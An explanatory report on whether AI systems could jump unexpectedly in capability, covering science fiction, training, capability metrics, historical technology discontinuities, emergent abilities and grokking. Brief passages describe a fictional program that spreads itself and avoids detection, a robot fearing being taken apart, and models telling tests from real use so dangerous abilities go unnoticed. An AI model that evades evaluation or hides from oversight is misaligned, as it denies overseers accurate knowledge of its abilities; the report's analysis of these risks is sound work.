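# Whether an AI system could gain unforeseen capabilities through a sudden breakthrough, merged software or a physical accident

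## What does the claim say, and what would count as an unforeseen jump?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that an AI system could suddenly become far more capable than anyone expected. The cause might be an unexpected scientific breakthrough, a set of programs that happen to combine into something stronger, or a physical accident. The idea had appeared in science fiction by the 1950s, long before there were machines it might apply to. It now comes up in arguments about how fast AI is improving and whether developers know what they are about to build.

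A system's capability is what it can do when its users prompt it properly and give it suitable tools and enough time. This includes abilities that nobody has yet found. Someone who later finds one learns something about the system but does not make it more capable.

The claim covers four routes, each with a different mechanism. The first is a research breakthrough, in which a person or an AI system finds a better way to build or train AI and the next system is much stronger than its predecessors. This would come as a shock only if other researchers had missed the idea and it produced large gains almost at once instead of after years of refinement. The second is an ability that appears unplanned during ordinary training, when developers enlarge a model to improve it generally and it becomes able to do something specific that they never aimed at. The third is combination, in which somebody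 merges or connects limited parts and the result is powerful. The novelist Vernor Vinge's suggestion that large computer networks might "wake up" is a version of this. The fourth is a physical accident, in which lightning, a cosmic ray or a manufacturing fault alters a machine and makes it work better.

All of these concern ability, which is easy to confuse with danger. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies the ways an AI system might become dangerous by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause (deliberate design, mistakes, the system's surroundings, or changes the system makes to itself). One example involves cosmic rays. If a single bit of memory marked a system as friendly, a stray particle that flipped the bit would make it unfriendly, which Yampolskiy rates as highly unlikely but not impossible. The flip would change the system's goals without changing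 its abilities. Yampolskiy also considered the film plot in which a machine becomes self-aware and rebels, and judged it probably the least likely path.

### The idea in fiction

In Fredric Brown's 1954 story "Answer", two engineers solder the last connection in a circuit that joins the computers of 96 billion planets. One of them asks the new machine whether there is a God, a question no single machine has been able to answer, and it replies that now there is. When the other man leaps for the switch, lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. The neuroscientist Christof Koch retells the story in *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a 2015 Scientific American review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

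In Brown's story, intelligence accumulates as computers are connected. The combined machine has the decisive ability from the moment the circuit closes, although no single computer has it and nobody needs to design or teach anything further. The SF Encyclopedia calls the story a classic instance of AI as an emergent phenomenon, a by-product of sufficiently complex data processing. It lists similar stories such as Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial 'F' for Frankenstein" (1965), in which the world's telephone network plays the same part.

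In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a student writes a program that breaks into other computers, copies itself there and remembers its failed attempts so that it can improve the next attack. He believes he has shut it down, but three years later it occupies some 20,000 mainframes and converses in fluent English. It explains that its instructions to find resources and avoid detection worked like hunger and fear, and that with enough storage it became intelligent. Ryan thus assumes that intelligence comes from a simple goal, feedback from failure and a lot of hardware, which is nearer to present practice than anything in Brown. But the amount of hardware he imagines is far from present practice, since the 20,000 machines together have about 5.8 gigabytes of memory, less than an ordinary laptop.

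The film *Short Circuit* (1986) gives an example of a physical accident. Lightning surges through a laboratory's power grid into a military robot and scrambles its programming. The robot then escapes, learns language and comes to fear being taken apart. The film leaves open whether the robot already had everything a mind requires and its programming was holding it back, or whether a random surge created one by chance.

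### How developers build a modern model

Present-day AI systems gain their abilities through training, which limits which of these plots could come true. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts for policymakers, describes the process in stages. A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights. Training consists of showing the network examples, measuring its mistakes and adjusting the weights to reduce them. In a network for images, the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones faces, though no programmer wrote a rule for either.

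Developers choose the data, the size of the network and the goal of training, but the training procedure finds the weights, so a model can have abilities that nobody planned. An engineer who reads the weights sees a very long list of numbers, with no description of what the model can do.

The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage, and training adjusts its weights according to the token that actually came next. This runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then prepares the resulting base model for use. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones; in mathematics and programming, a computer can often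 check the answer. This stage produces reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Doing so uses more computing power, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software and science. Finally, developers connect the model to tools and surrounding software so that it can search the web, run code or act over many steps.

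Much of this later work is elicitation, which means drawing out abilities that the base model already has. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post on OpenAI's website, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that pretraining creates something with abilities that are hard to predict, and that targeted elicitation follows. GPT-4 turned out to make productive use of step-by-step reasoning, and that observation prompted the deliberate effort that led to reasoning models. Pachocki acknowledges that new methods blur the line between phases of training.

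Elicitation also means that people can notice an ability long after the model gained it. Long after a model's training has ended, researchers sometimes find simple techniques that greatly improve its results on certain tasks, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. To an outsider, such a discovery looks like a sudden gain.

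### Three yardsticks

Whether something counts as a jump depends on what one measures. The measure closest to the training process is loss, also called log-perplexity: the average error of a model's text predictions. For a text of N tokens it is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero, though nobody knows how close to zero real text allows. OpenAI reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on the company's own code. Losses below 0.8 came with what the post calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the right token a typical probability of about 37 per cent (a geometric average); at 0.76 the figure is about 47 per cent.

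Loss is easy to compute and has a precise meaning, but it does not directly measure anything users care about, and companies cannot easily compare scores because they train and test on different data. It also leaves out changes made after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the post, that the published curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anyone watching only loss would have concluded that OpenAI's models had barely improved during a period when post-training made them much more useful.

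Benchmark indices take the opposite approach and start from test results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and no single one stays informative for long: weak models all score near zero, strong ones near 100 per cent. An index combines many benchmarks into one scale. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) modelled the chance that a given AI model answers a given question correctly as

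P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty and a its discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once. The units are a convention. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which does not make GPT-5 fifteen per cent better.

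Under the same formula, steady progress can produce a sudden jump in a test score. If a model's ability rises by two units a year, its success rate on a question with a discrimination of 1 can go from 12 per cent to 50 to 88 over two years. On a question with a discrimination of 3, the same progress would take it from 0.25 per cent to 50 to more than 99.

The remaining measure, the time horizon, expresses ability in human working time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve of each model's success rate against task length and finds the length at which success falls to 50 per cent. The AXRP podcast episode *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon is 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person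 that long, however long the model itself takes. At a higher required success rate, its horizon is shorter.

METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's later update, puts the newer estimate at roughly three and a half months, or about tenfold a year. On an ordinary axis, a quantity that keeps doubling always seems to have just started rising sharply, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth combined. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the same data form a straight line. Nobody has shown that twice the horizon means twice the ability, so neither plot gives the true shape of progress.

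A model's performance can rise abruptly on tasks that require many steps to go right in a row. The essay *Why Science Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* compares such a test to a combination lock, which stays shut until every number is correct. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the whole task about 12 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it completes the task about 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, about 82 per cent. A gradual fall in the error per step can therefore turn a model that usually fails the task into one a business could rely on. Researchers dispute how many of language models' "emergent" abilities, which smaller models seem to lack and larger ones have, arise in this way.

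The abrupt curve is real too, because it tracks whether a system completes the task, which is what users need. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had improved only incrementally but had still crossed an "invisible capability line", beyond which many harder coding problems became solvable (Willison 2026). Measures can also disagree for reasons other than how their scores are calculated. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep on three measures, including its general index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. A fourth measure, built from unusual machine-learning tasks with five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that accelerated lean towards programming and mathematics, where developers had concentrated their training, so part of the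 difference probably lies in the models themselves.

### What makes a gain an unforeseen jump

People who call a gain "sudden" or "unexpected" may mean any of four things, and a gain can have each property without the rest.

A gain is large relative to trend if it greatly exceeds what past progress would suggest. Such a gain is called a discontinuity, and its size is the number of years that progress at the earlier rate would have needed to produce it. A gain is unpredicted if informed people did not expect it at about that time. This is a matter of degree, because a forecaster may be right that models will get better at mathematics but wrong by years about when. It also depends on who is forecasting, since a company can anticipate a result months before the public does.

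A gain is unexplained if, even afterwards, nobody can say what in the training or the weights produced it. Developers can still predict an improvement without knowing how the network achieves it, by using scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data and computing power. Finally, a gain is unintended if nobody was trying to bring it about.

OpenAI's results in mathematics have only some of these properties. For more than a year, the company had been testing its models on open mathematical problems. When it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, groundbreaking solutions began to arrive one after another. The gain was intended, since researchers had posed the problems hoping for answers. Its timing was unpredicted, and OpenAI stresses that nobody could tell beforehand that such abilities would appear at those levels of loss. Why the results started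 at that level is also unexplained, because the post links them to better prediction but gives no mechanism for the threshold. The size of the gain depends on the measure, since the model was one more step down the loss curve but solved far more problems than any earlier model.

The strong form of the claim requires a gain that is both large and unpredicted. For the accident routes, the gain must also be unintended, whereas a breakthrough is usually something its discoverers were looking for. The gain doesn't have to be unexplained for any of the routes. Gains in neural networks often go unexplained even when they occur exactly as predicted, so the lack of an explanation is weak evidence of anything unusual.

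### Why warning time matters

Safety work takes longer than training. Developers have to devise tests for a dangerous ability, build safeguards and secure the weights against theft, and governments need longer still to pass laws. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Foreseeing a large gain in capability eases the dilemma because people can prepare for it, whereas a large surprise leaves them no time to gather evidence beforehand.

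Even good tests may not restore that interval. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Models have since become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can more easily go undetected. Koch, following Bostrom, doubted that the arrival of a superintelligent machine would come with any clear signal like the sonic boom of the first supersonic flight in 1947.

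Even a small gain can cause trouble. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* argues that models can go quickly from doing something occasionally to doing it reliably, as happened with programming, and predicts the same for persuasion, biology and AI research. If that is right, a model improving along an ordinary trend could still catch developers unprepared if they had misjudged the point at which it would become reliable.

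Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once losses reach roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and acknowledges that OpenAI may not be testing for them. The post proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not pass until their methods for understanding and monitoring models had caught up. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that the proposal named neither a first limit nor a date.

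## How often has technology jumped far ahead of its past trend?

If large discontinuities were common in the history of technology, a sudden gain in AI would need no special explanation. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked for them in the records of ships, bridges, explosives, books and other technologies. The researchers worked on it until at least 2019 and last revised the results substantially in 2020.

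### How the study measured a discontinuity

Researchers at AI Impacts looked for technologies that might have jumped ahead of their past trends by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty for suggestions and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They collected about ninety suggestions but never finished examining some fifty of them, according to the group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. For each technology they took up, they looked for a metric with usable historical data. The choice of metric can determine the result. A new cotton gin, for instance, might raise the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day without making clean cotton any cheaper.

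For every new record in a dataset, the researchers estimated how fast the metric had been improving up to the previous record. They assumed either linear progress (the same amount each year) or exponential progress (the same percentage each year), and leaned towards exponential in doubtful cases. They relied on their own judgement to decide where a trend began. If progress sped up, they waited for two fast points in a row before treating the higher rate as the new trend. For a linear trend, the size of a discontinuity is then

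years = (new value − value the trend predicted for that date) / earlier yearly rate.

Take the record speed for crossing the Atlantic. Passenger liners raised it from 10.98 knots in 1841 to 26.06 knots in 1909, an average of 0.2213 knots a year. At that rate it would have reached about 28.2 knots by June 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight in a modified bomber. They averaged 106 knots. The discontinuity is therefore (106 − 28.2) / 0.2213, or roughly 350 years. AI Impacts lists it as 351, along with six others for the same metric:

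| Year | Crossing | Knots | Discontinuity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Columbus's second voyage | 5.8 | 1,465 |
| 1884 | *Oregon* (steamship) | 18.6 | 10 |
| 1919 | First non-stop flight | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor (airliner) | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation (airliner) | 288 | 25 |
| 1973 | Concorde | 1,035 | 19 |
| 1974 | SR-71 (spy plane) | 1,569 | 21 |

The figures are less exact than they look. If one assumes that the liners' speed had been growing by a constant percentage, the 1919 flight was about 101 years ahead of the trend instead of 351. The largest number in the table is for Columbus's second voyage, which involved no new technology. AI Impacts suggests that he crossed faster than on his first voyage because of chance, a more experienced crew and the fact that he was now sailing there intentionally.

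The researchers therefore sorted discontinuities by both size and robustness. They called a discontinuity substantial if it equaled at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equaled at least a hundred. They called it robust if one of them judged that it clearly broke with a well-established trend. Columbus's second voyage is large but not robust, because two or three data points are too few to establish a trend.

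### The ten clearest cases

The investigation covers 21 case studies and 38 trends, and 20 of the trends had at least one substantial discontinuity. In total, 63 events produced 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. Only 20 of the 88 passed the test of robustness, and 14 of those were also large. These 14 came from ten events, because a single event can break several records. The 1919 flight, for example, counts for both passengers and military payloads.

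Katja Grace (2020) describes how each of the ten events came about in *Discontinuous progress in history*. Readers can use her accounts to consider whether anybody had planned, predicted or understood each event, though AI Impacts did not classify them this way.

| Event | Metric | Size (years) | Planned or accidental? | Predicted? | Understood at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | about 8,500 | Planned | No known forecast | Well enough to build it |
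| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 | Planned | By its builders | Yes |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Planned | By its backers | Yes, from telegraphs on land |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Planned | By its backers; the public had lost confidence | Yes |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Planned | By its makers | Yes |
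| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed | 351 | Planned | Yes; several teams were competing for a prize | Yes |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | about 130 | Planned | By its designers | Partly; it relied on an unconfirmed theory |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 | Planned | By insiders, a few years ahead | Yes |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 | Planned | Possible from the trend in rocket speed | Yes |
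| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | Researchers were looking for it | No | No |

None of the ten discontinuities was an accident. In nine of them, people set out to build the thing that broke the record, and the work took long enough that they, at least, knew what was coming. A discontinuity in this sense would surprise someone who knew only the metric's past values, but it need not surprise everyone.

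Several of the events followed gradual progress that the metric could not show. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed that the fastest liner reached in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend. But aircraft could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles across until 1919, and by then they were far faster than ships, so sixteen years of improvement appeared in the record at once. The missile is a clearer example, because a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight and can only cross an ocean if it starts out very fast, at some 7,000 knots by Grace's rough calculation. The first one to cross the Atlantic was certain to beat aeroplanes by an enormous margin, and anyone following rocket speeds could have worked that out beforehand.

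Other records reflect what people wanted to build more than what they were able to build. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, wanted a ship that large. It never filled its holds and lost money for years, and about forty years passed before anyone built a bigger one. The German army used the Paris Gun, which could send a shell 42 kilometres up, mainly to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. Even the first Atlantic cable was an advance only for short messages. It took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

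### Nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors

Two of the ten events came from new basic science and are closer to an unforeseen breakthrough. One was the nuclear bomb. Engineers rate an explosive by the mass of TNT that would do the same work as one unit of it. Over roughly a thousand years, this figure had risen from about 0.5, for early gunpowder, to a little under 2. The bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 reached about 4,500. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at almost 7,000 years of progress on an exponential trend, and at more than 3,000 years on the other trends it tests.

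Physics explains most of the jump from conventional explosives to nuclear weapons. Nuclear reactions release far more energy per unit of mass than chemical ones, and there was no intermediate energy source for engineers to develop first. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, which rules out starting with a very small bomb, but AI Impacts doubts that this threshold explains the size of the gap. Money also contributed, as the Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably much more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

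People outside the project had very little warning of the first nuclear weapons. A few years earlier, even physicists did not generally think such weapons were possible, according to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*. The United States tried to build them almost as soon as it realised that it could, according to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*. Data on earlier explosives would not have helped anyone foresee them, but news from physics laboratories would have. The case fits the strong form of the claim for most of the world, but not for the scientists and officials involved, who knew roughly what they were trying to make.

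The same event looks different when measured by cost. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton around 1920. The early atomic bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, counting only the expense of making one more bomb, or about $111,000 including development. The comparison is rough, partly because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it shows no sudden drop in the cost of explosive power.

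Superconductors, which lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, turned out to work at much higher temperatures than experts expected. Physicists found the first one in 1911, at 4.2 kelvin (about −269 °C), and by the early 1980s the record was still below 30 kelvin. The accepted explanation of superconductivity, BCS theory, seemed to rule out anything much warmer. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin, which was surprising mostly because it was a ceramic. A related material, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, reached 93 kelvin the next year. The record had risen by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year up to 1986, so the trend predicted about 35.4 kelvin for 1987. The jump beyond that prediction was equal to (93 − 35.4) / 0.41, or about 140, years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives these figures.

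This is the only one of the ten that was large, unpredicted even by specialists, and unexplained by the theory of the day. Researchers were, however, deliberately looking for warmer superconductors. They also had a kind of warning a year earlier, when the 35-kelvin material showed that the supposed limit was unreliable. That was partly luck, because they could have found the more spectacular material first.

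Fast progress followed, and by 1993 the record was above 130 kelvin. This pattern is typical of the study. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity, although she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. But the faster rate may not last. At ordinary pressure, the superconducting record then stayed at about 133 kelvin for more than 30 years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*. Physicists at the University of Houston have since raised it to 151 kelvin.

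### Problems with applying the results to AI

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. That figure does not apply directly to AI, because the researchers chose technologies that somebody already suspected of having jumped. AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. But some of the trends cover only short periods, so the researchers may have missed discontinuities outside those periods.

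With older technologies, gradual progress can also look like a leap because historians have lost track of the intermediate steps. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear in the data as a discontinuity of more than a thousand years, but AI Impacts suspects this is because it doesn't know about other early gins. Grace expects the data to contain many small errors but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten main events.

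The assumed curve can affect the estimated size of a jump even more than the data do. A hyperbola, which climbs ever faster towards a fixed date, fits the sizes of British warships before the *Great Eastern* better than a line or an exponential does. If we assume that ships in general follow that hyperbola, the *Great Eastern* was 11 to 13 years early instead of 400.

Fame is also a poor guide to which technologies jumped far ahead of their past trend. Penicillin produced no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling quickly. AlexNet, the neural network whose success at labelling images in 2012 persuaded many researchers to use neural networks, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, which covered just two years. The ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out.

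Nuño Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. After reading up on each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. He rated the discontinuity as big in 12 of the 50 (24 per cent): aviation, nuclear technology, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and the polymerase chain reaction (a method of copying DNA).

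Sempere's standard was looser than AI Impacts'. He listed petroleum because its use began to grow rapidly around 1850, and radar because several countries developed it very quickly during the Second World War. Both could have happened without any single jump far above trend. Sempere allowed for this by assuming that about a third of his twelve technologies would count as large and robust under closer study, which leaves four out of 50, or 8 per cent. The assumption is plausible, but he did not test it.

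### Does heavy investment make progress smoother?

Developers already put more money and effort into improving AI than went into most of these technologies. AI Impacts argues that when people care about a metric, they search hard for ways to raise it and usually find many small improvements. They use up the easy gains as they go, so these don't accumulate for one lucky inventor to find all at once, as they can over decades when nobody is working on a metric.

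The data give some support for this. Most buyers of explosives care more about cost than energy per weight, and energy per weight is what jumped in 1945. Atlantic crossings also fit. From 1841 to 1909, when shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner, the speed record had one discontinuity, of ten years. After 1919, when fewer people cared about the record for its own sake, it had four, of 19 to 25 years each. Across the whole study, the 16 metrics that describe a product feature, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 metrics. Many of those product features were not what buyers mainly wanted.

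AI Impacts says that the Atlantic record supports the idea only weakly, and Grace lists it as an open question. The Manhattan Project shows that a sudden surge of spending can produce a discontinuity, so the argument applies only to investment that is already high and steady. It also depends on researchers knowing where to look. Chemists could have spent any sum on better chemical explosives without getting near the energy of a nuclear bomb. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano, who expects gradual progress, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who does not, disagree about whether AI has an undiscovered equivalent of nuclear fission.

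### The base rate

After these corrections, perhaps one technology in ten has a large and clear discontinuity somewhere in its history, and an estimate of one in three looks too high. AI Impacts found that such discontinuities occurred at an average rate of about 0.1 per cent per trend per year. Sempere reached the same figure by multiplying a chance of about 10 per cent that a technology ever has such a discontinuity by a chance of about 1 per cent a year if it does. The agreement is weaker support for the figure than it seems, because AI Impacts' average includes long stretches of ancient history with few records. Most of the discontinuities it found came after 1800, so the rate for a modern technology may well be higher. For AI, Sempere intuitively raised his two figures to 30 per cent and 2 per cent, giving 0.6 per cent a year.

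At 0.1 per cent a year, any one metric has about a 1 per cent chance of a large, robust discontinuity in a decade, but someone who followed a hundred independent metrics should expect to see about one over the same decade. AI researchers follow many benchmarks, so a leap on one of them is weak evidence of a leap in general ability.

This kind of base rate also leaves out most of the surprises that would matter in AI, because it measures jumps in years of earlier progress and AI moves fast. Suppose the length of task a model can complete doubles every seven months, as METR first estimated. A ten-year discontinuity, the smallest that AI Impacts would record, would multiply that length by about 145,000. A two-year discontinuity would multiply it by about eleven, enough to take a model from one-hour tasks to tasks that fill more than a working day. That would alarm any developer who had not prepared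 for it, but the study would not include it. For the same reason, the smooth record of chess programs is only modest evidence that AI progress never jumps.

The study contains no example of the accident routes, but it does not rule them out. If accidents caused a quarter of all large, robust discontinuities, a random set of ten would include no accidental ones about 6 per cent of the time. The study's set was also not random, because people asked for famous leaps in technology tend to think of inventions.

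## Do new abilities appear suddenly as language models grow?

People planned, or were at least looking for, each of the ten clearest leaps in the history of technology. Language models are unusual because their developers often learn what a larger model can do only after training it. In 2022, researchers, mostly at Google, reported that dozens of abilities seemed to appear suddenly once a model reached a certain size. Critics replied that the jumps were an artifact of the tests.

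### Abilities that seemed to need a certain size

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They gathered published results for several model families, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, whose members differ mainly in size. They plotted each model's score on a task against the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. In most tests, the prompt contained a few worked examples followed by a new question, and the model received no further training.

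Scores on many tasks improved steadily with model size, but on others they stayed close to random guessing through several sizes and then rose well above it. For some tasks in the second group, the table gives the smallest model that succeeded.

| Ability | Model family | Number of weights | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
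| Adding and subtracting numbers of four or five digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Doing better on mathematical word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Recognising whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

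The last row shows a failed prediction. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context when given a single example. Its developers suspected that its design or training goal was the cause, and they suggested training a differently designed model of similar size. PaLM later succeeded without that redesign because it was much larger.

These abilities were unintended in the sense that nobody had built the tasks into pretraining. Wei and colleagues added that probably nobody knew every task existing models could do. They also listed abilities that even the largest models of 2022 lacked but that might emerge later, including challenging mathematics. OpenAI's results on open mathematical problems show that models have since gained that ability.

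However, the sizes in the table are not fixed thresholds. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights scored above chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Better training data may explain the difference. Researchers at first found that training a model to follow written instructions helped only at 68 billion weights or more, but another group soon achieved something similar with 11 billion. "Sudden" is also a loose description when the models being compared differ so much in size. OpenAI offered the public four GPT-3 models, of which the third had 6.7 billion weights and the fourth had 175 billion.

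### How a scoring rule can create a jump

A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer is like a combination lock. If a model gets each of k steps right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability pᵏ. For a task of 30 steps:

| Success rate per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
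| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

The average number of wrong steps falls steadily, but the chance of a perfect result seems to leap.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that most reported emergence had this cause. They began from the scaling laws, under which a model's loss per token falls smoothly as the number of weights N grows:

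loss = (c / N)^β, so p = e^(−loss) and accuracy ≈ p^L,

where c and β are positive constants and L is the number of tokens in the answer. The exponent L is what bends a gentle curve into a steep one. The tokens in a real answer are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged, but the formula matched the shape of the published curves.

Small test sets make the effect worse. A model with a 0.1 per cent chance of answering each question perfectly will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions, and its developers will conclude that it lacks the ability.

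Schaeffer and colleagues checked both points on the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, instead of marking it right or wrong, the jump disappeared and the models improved steadily with size. When they kept right-or-wrong marking but generated many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They then examined emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench. More than 92 per cent appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the correct text, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all tasks used these two rules, which are among the most common ways to mark a test. But the group also rescored the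 LaMDA models on tasks where they had seemed to jump, using a measure that gives partial credit based on the probabilities a model assigns, and the jumps disappeared.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that there was no evidence that the whole was greater than the sum of its parts. Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this argument, finding that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still flat. They thought the scoring method was an incomplete explanation, because it did not show why the scores rose where they did or why emergence also appeared on simple classification tasks, which don't require a long, exactly correct answer.

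The critique is convincing for arithmetic in GPT-3. But users still need the whole answer to be right. A smooth rise in p helps a forecaster only if somebody has measured p in earlier models and knows roughly how many steps the task takes. Schaeffer and colleagues also did not look inside the networks, where some changes are abrupt however one measures them.

### Grokking: a sudden jump with a gradual cause

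The most thoroughly explained jump comes from very small networks. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on simple mathematical tables. Some went from guessing randomly on new examples to answering them perfectly, long after they had memorised the training examples. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network was doing. They used modular addition, which works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. Their clock had 113 hours, which gives 12,769 possible sums. They trained a single-layer network on 30 per cent of the sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums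 rose to nearly 100 per cent.

From the finished weights, Nanda and colleagues reconstructed the following method for adding two numbers, a and b:

1. The network turns each number into an angle, wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It stores the sine and cosine of each angle.
2. It combines them with a rule from school trigonometry, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar rule for the sine. This adds the angles. A sum larger than 113 simply goes past a full circle, so the network never has to subtract 113.
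3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It repeats this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. With one value alone, the best wrong answer would score 0.998. With five, the waves reinforce one another fully only at the right answer.

To test this account, the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network, and its performance fell to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, its performance improved slightly.

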